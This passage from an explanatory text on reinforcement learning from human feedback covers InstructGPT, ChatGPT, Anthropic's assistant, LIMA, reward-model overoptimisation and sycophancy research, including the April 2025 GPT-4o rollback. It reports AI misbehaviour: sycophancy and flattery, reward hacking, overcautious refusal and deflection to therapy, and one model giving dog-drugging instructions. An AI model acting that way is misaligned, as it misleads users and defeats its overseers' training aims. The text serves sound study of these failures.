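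GPT-3 struggled partly because its prompts didn't show what kind of answer was expected. In a *few-shot* version, each customer's prompt followed a prefix with examples of instructions and good answers. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and the final choice was based on the reward model's scores. InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons against this version.

When a prompt supplied all the information the answer should contain, as in a request for a summary, InstructGPT added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did, so the model had not just learned the preferences of the people who trained it. Most test prompts came from people already using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage,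 but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

InstructGPT also followed instructions that it should have questioned. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as much when given no instruction, and much more when told to be offensive. Labellers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truth and harmlessness during training, but put truth and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used to judge InstructGPT.

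The table shows how the largest models did on public benchmarks when given a few worked examples before each question. SQuADv2 and DROP contain questions about passages, and many of those in DROP require arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a text. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the figure is the share of answers that an automatic grader rated both true and informative.

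| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO without pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

The pretraining term recovered most of what PPO had lost, and it didn't noticeably affect labellers' preferences. But supervised fine-tuning had also caused some of the losses. On DROP without worked examples, the score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.8 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 13.1 after PPO. The pretraining term only brought it back to 15.2.

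### Demonstrations and the reward model compared

InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 came from both demonstrations and a reward model. Comparing each with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which learned from demonstrations alone, separates the two effects. Labellers preferred the SFT model to few-shot GPT-3, and they preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons. The reward model therefore added a lot to the gains from demonstrations.

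The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough idea of the gains from GPT-3 to the SFT model and from the SFT model to InstructGPT. InstructGPT's win rate of 85% over GPT-3 corresponds to a score gap of 1.735, and its 73.4% over the SFT model corresponds to 1.015. That leaves a gap of 0.72 between the SFT model and GPT-3, or a 67% win rate for the SFT model. But combining gaps like this isn't reliable here. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on T0, a collection of public language tasks, and the resulting model won 26.8% of comparisons against the SFT model. Adding the gaps predicts that InstructGPT would beat the T0 model 88% of the time, but it won only 79%. If the method generally overstates combined gaps, 67% is too low for the SFT model, and the two gains may have been about equal.

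On TruthfulQA, demonstrations raised the score by two points, and PPO raised it by another 48. Labellers were instructed to reward truthfulness, so a preference for accurate answers may have carried over to questions like these. Some of the gain may also come from caution. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much on simple questions because they told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

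There are two reasons not to credit the whole 73.4% to comparisons. First, labellers wrote 89% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, while 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for PPO came from customers, as did the test prompts. InstructGPT was therefore trained on more realistic requests. Second, its training took far more human work, because labellers ranked outputs in addition to writing demonstrations. Nobody tested how much the same effort would have achieved if spent on writing more demonstrations for customers' prompts.

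### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but never published a paper on its training like the one on InstructGPT. The main source is a short announcement in which OpenAI (2022) said it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with "slight differences in the data collection setup". OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022.

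Most of the differences between InstructGPT and ChatGPT involved conversation. Only about 8% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model dataset were chats. For ChatGPT's demonstrations, people OpenAI called AI trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see a model's suggestions as they wrote. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form and mixed it with the new dialogues.

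OpenAI collected rankings using conversations between trainers and the chatbot. It picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. The reward model could therefore learn what makes a good reply in the middle of a conversation, such as taking account of a correction two messages earlier. OpenAI then trained the chatbot with PPO and repeated the process several times.

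The ChatGPT announcement doesn't give the number of trainers, dialogues, rankings or repetitions, the size of the reward model, or the strength of the KL penalty. It also doesn't specify whether OpenAI kept the pretraining term. OpenAI published no comparison between ChatGPT and a version trained only on the dialogues, so the claim that the reward model made ChatGPT good rests on the InstructGPT results and the similarity of the methods.

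OpenAI was more open about ChatGPT's faults. It sometimes gave wrong or nonsensical answers that sounded plausible. It could claim not to know something and then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question. It guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking, and it sometimes complied with harmful requests or showed bias. It was also wordy and overused certain phrases, which OpenAI attributed to overoptimisation and to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

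OpenAI gave three reasons why the wrong answers were hard to fix:

1. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against.
2. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
3. Demonstrations can mislead a model, because the best answer depends on what the model knows and not on what the demonstrator knows.

The last reason is a serious problem for behavioural cloning. Suppose a trainer knows who designed an obscure bridge and writes down the name. If the model has no information about the bridge, the example teaches it to confidently name a designer when it doesn't know the answer. It would be better for this model to admit that it doesn't know, but the trainer has no reason to write that. In a comparison, a trainer can at least mark an invented name as worse than an admission of ignorance, but only if the trainer notices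 that the name is wrong.

### Weekly feedback at Anthropic

Anthropic published a much more detailed account of a similar chatbot seven months before ChatGPT appeared, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic used almost no demonstrations. Its 52-billion-parameter model was first trained with *context distillation*, which teaches a model to behave as if every prompt followed a set of sample conversations with a good assistant. The rest of the training relied on comparisons.

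Crowdworkers chatted with the model about anything they liked and chose between two responses at every turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response. These choices make up the HH-RLHF dataset, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used to test the effect of mixed aims.

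The researchers gave the crowdworkers little guidance on what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for how well they wrote rather than how well they judged. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. They also did little fact-checking, and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

In the last phase, about five weeks long, Bai and colleagues updated the system roughly once a week. They trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers chat with it. They then added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the combined data, and used it to train a new policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they had the crowdworkers chat with several versions of the policy during the same period.

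The Atari experiments had already shown that comparisons of an early policy's responses teach a reward model little about better ones, and the updates addressed this weakness. Good responses are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model was correct on 74% of the comparisons from the first phase, 70% of those with responses from best-of-n sampling, and 67% of those from the weekly phase.

The weekly models were clearly better, but they had also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test, training one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the first phase and another, with identical settings, on 44,000 drawn equally from all three phases. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Fresh comparisons were therefore more useful than the same number of old ones, although the crowdworkers may also have become better judges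 over time.

During much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain required about four times the divergence.

A small example shows why. Suppose a policy gives two responses with equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. Raising the probability of the better response to 0.6 increases the average reward by 0.1 and gives a divergence of 0.020. Raising it to 0.7 doubles the gain to 0.2 but roughly quadruples the divergence to 0.082. For small changes, the average reward grows in proportion to the change in probability, while the divergence grows roughly in proportion to the square of that change. Bai and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that most of their training stayed within the range where this approximation holds.

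A reward model's score is not the same as quality, so the researchers tested how far they could trust it. They split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on one reward model and scored its responses with both. The two sets of scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, which is a sign of overoptimisation. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

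The KL penalty did little to prevent this, because Bai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary, and relied on new comparisons to correct the reward model instead.

One obvious kind of overoptimisation was that some earlier policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing or deflecting is an easy way to avoid harm, so the policies learned it quickly, while they were still improving at being helpful. The data made this worse because crowdworkers in the harmful conversations always continued with the more harmful response, so after the first turn the reward model was rarely trained on really good replies to harmful requests. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

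Crowdworkers preferred the final model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn that this may not reflect performance on real tasks. Their largest models improved on every benchmark except the trivia test TriviaQA, while their small models got worse. These results don't contradict the InstructGPT results, because the two teams used mostly different benchmarks. InstructGPT also improved on HellaSwag, which both teams used.

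### Whether good demonstrations are enough

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case that it might be possible to train a chatbot without comparisons. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA, a language model with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

The researchers based this on what they called the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is true, a small number of excellent examples should be enough. The researchers took 750 examples from online communities, including Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant.

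Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other systems on 300 prompts:

| Compared with | LIMA's response was as good or better |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

These figures include ties. Crowdworkers still preferred GPT-4's response 57% of the time, but that is a small lead over a model with only 1,000 training examples.

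LIMA also won more often than not against a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. Both models had the same pretraining, so this is good evidence that the quality and variety of demonstrations matter more than their number. In tests on a smaller model, filtering examples from a single source for quality improved results, but using up to 16 times as many did not. The InstructGPT experiments also support this conclusion, since OpenAI's SFT model, with about 13,000 demonstrations, did better than versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about a million examples from public language tasks.

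Small additions could also have a large effect. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations, and in ten test chats the model failed to respond properly in 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 conversations, it failed in only 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%.

But the comparison with DaVinci003 doesn't show that reward models are unnecessary. The two systems came from different pretrained models, so LIMA could have won because LLaMA was better to begin with. A proper test would be to train LIMA further on comparisons and see whether people preferred the result. Zhou and colleagues didn't do this. Ouyang and colleagues ran that kind of test with GPT-3, and the version trained with a reward model won 73.4% of the time. Even if 1,000 examples are enough for a good chatbot, a reward model might still improve it considerably.

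LIMA also relied on human judgement to select training examples and the final model. The Stack Exchange examples were the top answers to highly rated questions, and each answer had a score of at least 10 from the site's users. In effect, many people had already compared the answers, so keeping the top ones was similar to best-of-n sampling with people as the reward model. Like OpenAI with its SFT models, the researchers found that a lower error in predicting held-out text didn't mean better responses, so they chose the final version of LIMA by hand, using 50 test prompts.

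LIMA's weaknesses were mostly in unusual situations. Its training data included 13 examples about harmful requests, and it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, LIMA suggested a drug and gave instructions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak response, and that commercial systems are more robust. They add that writing such careful examples takes a lot of effort and is hard to scale.

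The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't favour demonstrations over comparisons. Bai and colleagues had asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or only makes it concentrate on some of its existing ones. They suggested that the second might be true as long as the reward rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The exact solution for the KL-penalised policy also fits this idea, since it only changes the probabilities of responses that the reference policy could already give. If later training mainly selects good behaviour, a reward model could be just as suitable as a set of examples.

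*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) raised doubts about how LIMA's success was measured. It fine-tuned one model on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8k, a set of maths problems. It had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, choose between their answers to new maths problems. The LIMA-trained model won more often, even though many of its answers were wrong. This suggests that a pleasant style can win comparisons that should depend on correctness. The result weakens the evidence for LIMA, but reward models are vulnerable to the same problem because they are trained on comparisons.

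Cost is the other unresolved part of the dispute. Ranking a few responses usually takes less effort than writing a good one, but neither the InstructGPT experiment nor the one on Reddit summaries held total effort constant. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) sets out a fairer comparison, in which a developer divides a fixed budget for human data between demonstrations and preferences. However, it treats the engineering costs of the two methods as equal, even though a developer who uses only SFT doesn't have to train a reward model or run PPO, which is one of the main practical advantages of demonstrations. It also covers only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it can't settle how OpenAI should have spent its labellers' time on a model the size of GPT-3.

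## Where the learned reward departs from what people want

Training a policy against a reward model helps only while the model's scores reflect what people want. This can fail because the judges are wrong, because the reward model generalizes wrongly from correct judgements, or because the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites an example of a *judging error*, in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball instead of grasping it. The judges couldn't tell the difference, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

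*Misreading* can happen even when the judgements are right. T-REX's reward model was trained on correctly ranked Pong games but learned to favour long games instead of wins.

In *exploitation*, the policy or a best-of-n search finds responses that the reward model gets wrong. Gao and colleagues asked a language model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small reward model to pick the best answer. From 10 samples, it picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The small reward model scored the sponge answer 0.23 and the tornado answer 0.90, while a much larger one scored them 0.48 and −0.34.

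Exploitation can make a rare error common. Suppose a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 responses correctly but gives the other one far too high a score. This hardly matters on ordinary responses, but best-of-1,000 sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses, has a 63% chance of picking an overrated one.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen summaries get worse while the reward model's score kept rising, but they needed new human judgements for every policy they tested. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a *gold* reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better.

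The researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. Most runs had no KL penalty.

The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept going up. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

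best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy has an average score of 0. The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, increasing a makes the score rise faster, and increasing b makes it start falling sooner.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score is 0.75 when d is 1, peaks at 1 when d is 2, then falls to 0.75 when d is 3 and to 0 when d is 4. In general, the peak is at d = a / (2b). A d of 2 means a KL divergence of 4, which by the usual formula takes about 150 samples per prompt. A d of 3 takes about 22,000, and the extra samples would make the answers worse.

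For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the peak is about 1.8, where d is 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20. The formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because it gives an infinitely steep rise there.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data already collected.

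Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus random noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, a response with a proxy score 2 points above the mean then has a true score only 1 point above the mean, because noise accounts for the other half of its lead. But responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average.

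The gold score can fall only if the relation between the two scores changes. Gao and colleagues suggest that this happens when optimisation produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better within that data, but an answer ten times longer than any in the data may not be.

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies did little better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons clearly helped. A larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

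The experiment leaves out judging errors because it treats the gold model's labels as correct by definition. But the gold model also made mistakes. In the riddle about holes, it scored the best-of-30,000 answer, a sentence about potholes, higher than the sponge.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

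Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The gain at the peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but M and √M fitted much worse in every test.

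Aouad and colleagues also proved two limits on the gain in a simplified model. The gain can't exceed a constant times the square root of the KL divergence, which matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. It also can't exceed a constant times roughly √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, however far the policy moves. Developers should therefore let the policy move further when they have more comparisons, but only in proportion to log M.

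The pattern held when random noise made about a third of the labels wrong. But the experiments used no human judgements and didn't train a policy. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so they couldn't test whether reinforcement learning finds errors that sampling misses.

### Length bias

Length bias can involve all three faults. ChatGPT's trainers preferred longer answers, which is a judging error if users would rather have shorter ones. The reward model can add its own bias, as happened when Stiennon and colleagues' model favoured long summaries more than the labellers did. Optimisation can then exploit this bias. In separate experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

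Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length instead of information. The policy can then raise its score with padding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models relied more on simple features like length. But adding a correction for length didn't stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only feature involved.

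### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* in a chatbot means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for LLaMA 2. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on poems and arguments when users said they liked the text.

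To test whether human judgements encourage this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model then used these features to predict which response the crowdworkers chose. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

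Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won a comparison. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of winning. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias in any one comparison was small.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how optimisation can turn a small bias into a large one. If a response that agrees with a false claim has a 56% chance of winning a comparison, rather than 50%, its Bradley–Terry score is 0.24 higher than the alternative's. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.24 / 0.1), or about 11. If nothing else differed between the responses, a model that initially agreed 20% of the time would agree 74% of the time after training. A model that started at 1% would reach only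 10%, so models that rarely agree with false claims before this training are less at risk.

A reward model can encourage sycophancy even if it scores corrections higher on average. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten sycophantic responses score 0, and the tenth is so persuasive that it scores 4. Corrections then average 1 and sycophantic responses 0.4. With β at 10, training makes sycophancy slightly less common. With β at 1, it multiplies the probability of a correction by 2.7 and that of a sycophantic response by 6.4 on average, before rescaling, so sycophancy increases. A test of average scores could miss this problem because a few very high scores cause it. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that higher rewards for agreement were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every setup they tried.

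Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic response above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it favoured the sycophantic response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the correction with an explanation, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

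The researchers deliberately made the sycophantic responses convincing by using a related reward model to pick the best of 4,096. These percentages therefore show what can happen when a policy gets very good at persuasion, not how often the reward model would favour sycophancy in ordinary use.

They also used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often scored a sycophantic response above a truthful one.

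Optimisation doesn't always increase sycophancy. When the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-n sampling from an ordinary assistant, two of the three types they measured became less common, whereas two types increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. Some sycophancy was there before reinforcement learning started, so the reward model was not its only source.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from pretrained models to finished assistants. They found two kinds of behaviour that earlier studies had often treated as one. If a prompt already contained somebody's wrong answer, even pretrained models shifted towards it, and more so if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training kept roughly this ranking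 of sources.

The models' tendency to abandon an answer when the user objected came mostly from training after pretraining. When a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models mostly kept their answers. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of their least confident answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones.

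The models already showed this sycophancy after SFT. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in the OLMo 2 models, so sycophancy in a finished assistant does not by itself show that a reward model caused it. The main tests covered models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

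### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on sycophancy for not testing how people perceive it. Some evidence comes from users' reactions to an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and many users found it excessively flattering. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical praise for almost any idea, and even support for delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

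By this time, OpenAI combined several reward signals instead of relying on a single reward model trained on labellers' rankings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes signals for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response. The April update added another signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

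OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company didn't publish how much weight each signal had or a version of the model trained without the thumbs signal, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The thumbs signal is a likely cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it contributed.

The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released the update.

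The user trial wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. If people click thumbs-up when a chatbot flatters them, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing. OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, so praise for a bad business plan may get one even if the user regrets the praise after losing money.

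By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and started restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

### What makes a reward model good

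A reward model that ranks responses more accurately can still produce a worse policy. *RewardBench* (2024) measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, on prompts about chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after training.

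*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. The reward model usually must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. Existing models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The best model averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

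One part of the test uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above a wrong answer. If it scores "red" well above "green", the policy might learn to always answer "red". Measuring accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong answer wouldn't reveal this problem.

Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling, which makes sense because both involve picking the best of several ready-made responses. The benchmark was helpful but less reliable for PPO. Malik and colleagues found that results could get much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models. A developer who just picks the top-ranked reward model may therefore end up with a worse chatbot.

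The size of the gaps between scores also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses how quickly reinforcement learning changes a policy. In its equations, how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability depends on how far its reward is from the policy's average. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the policy learns very slowly, even if the model ranks the responses correctly.

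For example, suppose a policy gives three responses with equal probability, and A is better than B, which is better than C. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, so it orders every pair correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, so it puts B and C in the wrong order. A's score is 0.01 above the average under the first model and 0.63 above the average under the second. The less accurate model therefore pushes the policy towards the best response about 63 times as strongly.

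The *reward variance*, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, is about 0.00007 for the first model and 0.20 for the second. Multiplying all the first model's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, but no single multiplier helps if a reward model separates responses well for some prompts and hardly at all for others.

The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may easily distinguish a weak policy's good responses from its bad ones but give almost equal scores to everything from a stronger policy. No fixed set of responses can measure this for every policy, so developers need to test a reward model on responses from the policy they plan to train. They also need to have people judge the policy after training.

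### Remedies and the faults they address

The table lists five common remedies. Most of them help with misreading or exploitation, because both faults make the reward model's scores differ from its judges' judgments, and further training or checking can reduce that difference.

| Remedy | Fault it mainly addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Exploitation | Prevented gibberish in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, but did not raise the gold score for a given divergence in those of Gao and colleagues |
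| Early stopping | Exploitation | The gold score peaked while the proxy score was still rising |
| Ensembles | Misreading and exploitation | Reduced overoptimisation in earlier studies cited by Aouad and colleagues |
| Fresh comparisons | Misreading and exploitation | Produced a better policy than the same number of old comparisons in Bai and colleagues' test |
| Larger reward models | Misreading and exploitation | Had higher gold peaks and slower declines |

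In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. For a given divergence from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how fast the policy can change, which may be why the policies in Gao's experiments could improve without a penalty, while Ziegler and colleagues' policy soon produced nonsense.

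Early stopping works only if developers can tell when to stop, and they can't tell from the reward model's own score. People can judge the policy at intervals, or a second reward model trained on different comparisons can score it, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment. The second model's scores won't reveal an error it shares with the first, such as a preference for long answers that both learned from the same labellers.

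Ensembles have a similar weakness. If three reward models score a bad response 0.9, −0.2 and −0.3, the average is only 0.13, so the response no longer looks attractive. But if all three overrate it, averaging doesn't help. Aouad and colleagues cite a study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", meaning exploitation of the reward model.

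New comparisons let judges correct mistakes in the reward model that the current policy has learned to exploit. Gao and colleagues calculated that, in theory, splitting training over the same total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the final gold score. In the reinforcement learning example above, two stages would raise the gold score from 1.8 to 3.0.

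They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model works as well as the last. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, comparisons became harder to predict as the policies improved, so fresh comparisons probably help less than the formula suggests.

None of the five remedies corrects an error that most judges share. A larger reward model may learn the error more exactly, and new comparisons from the same people will repeat it. The GPT-4o update added a large amount of new user feedback, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more sycophantic.

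To correct judging errors, developers have to change the judgements or the reward. Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it. Best-of-n sampling then selected less sycophantic responses, so the reward model could already detect some of the sycophancy that it normally rewarded. The researchers also suggest combining more people's judgements and helping the judges, because crowdworkers without internet access had difficulty recognising the hardest misconceptions.

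Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with the user. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model, so the policy changes as little as possible. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a penalty that is too broad could discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right. The penalty also leaves in place any sycophancy that the starting model learned from pretraining or SFT.

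## Rewards from the policy itself, AI judges and automatic checks

The reward model behind InstructGPT was a separate network trained on people's comparisons of responses. Many developers have since stopped using a separate network, human judges or both. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. AI feedback replaces the human judges with another language model. For tasks such as programming, developers can run the answer and see whether it works. All these methods still need a way to separate good responses from bad ones, and a policy can learn the faults of that check just as it learns those of a reward model.

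### A reward inside the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This formula gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a known policy is the best one:

r(x, y) = β × log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

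Z(x) is still a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate this reward for real text. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β × log Z(x), so it cancels.

The earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 shows this. For β = 1, the logarithms of the ratios of the best policy's probabilities to the reference policy's are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is 0.77 lower than the corresponding reward, because log Z is 0.77, but consecutive values still differ by 1.

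DPO puts this difference into the pairwise loss for reward models and replaces π\* with the policy π that it is training:

loss = −log σ(β × log(π(better | x) / π_ref(better | x)) − β × log(π(worse | x) / π_ref(worse | x)))

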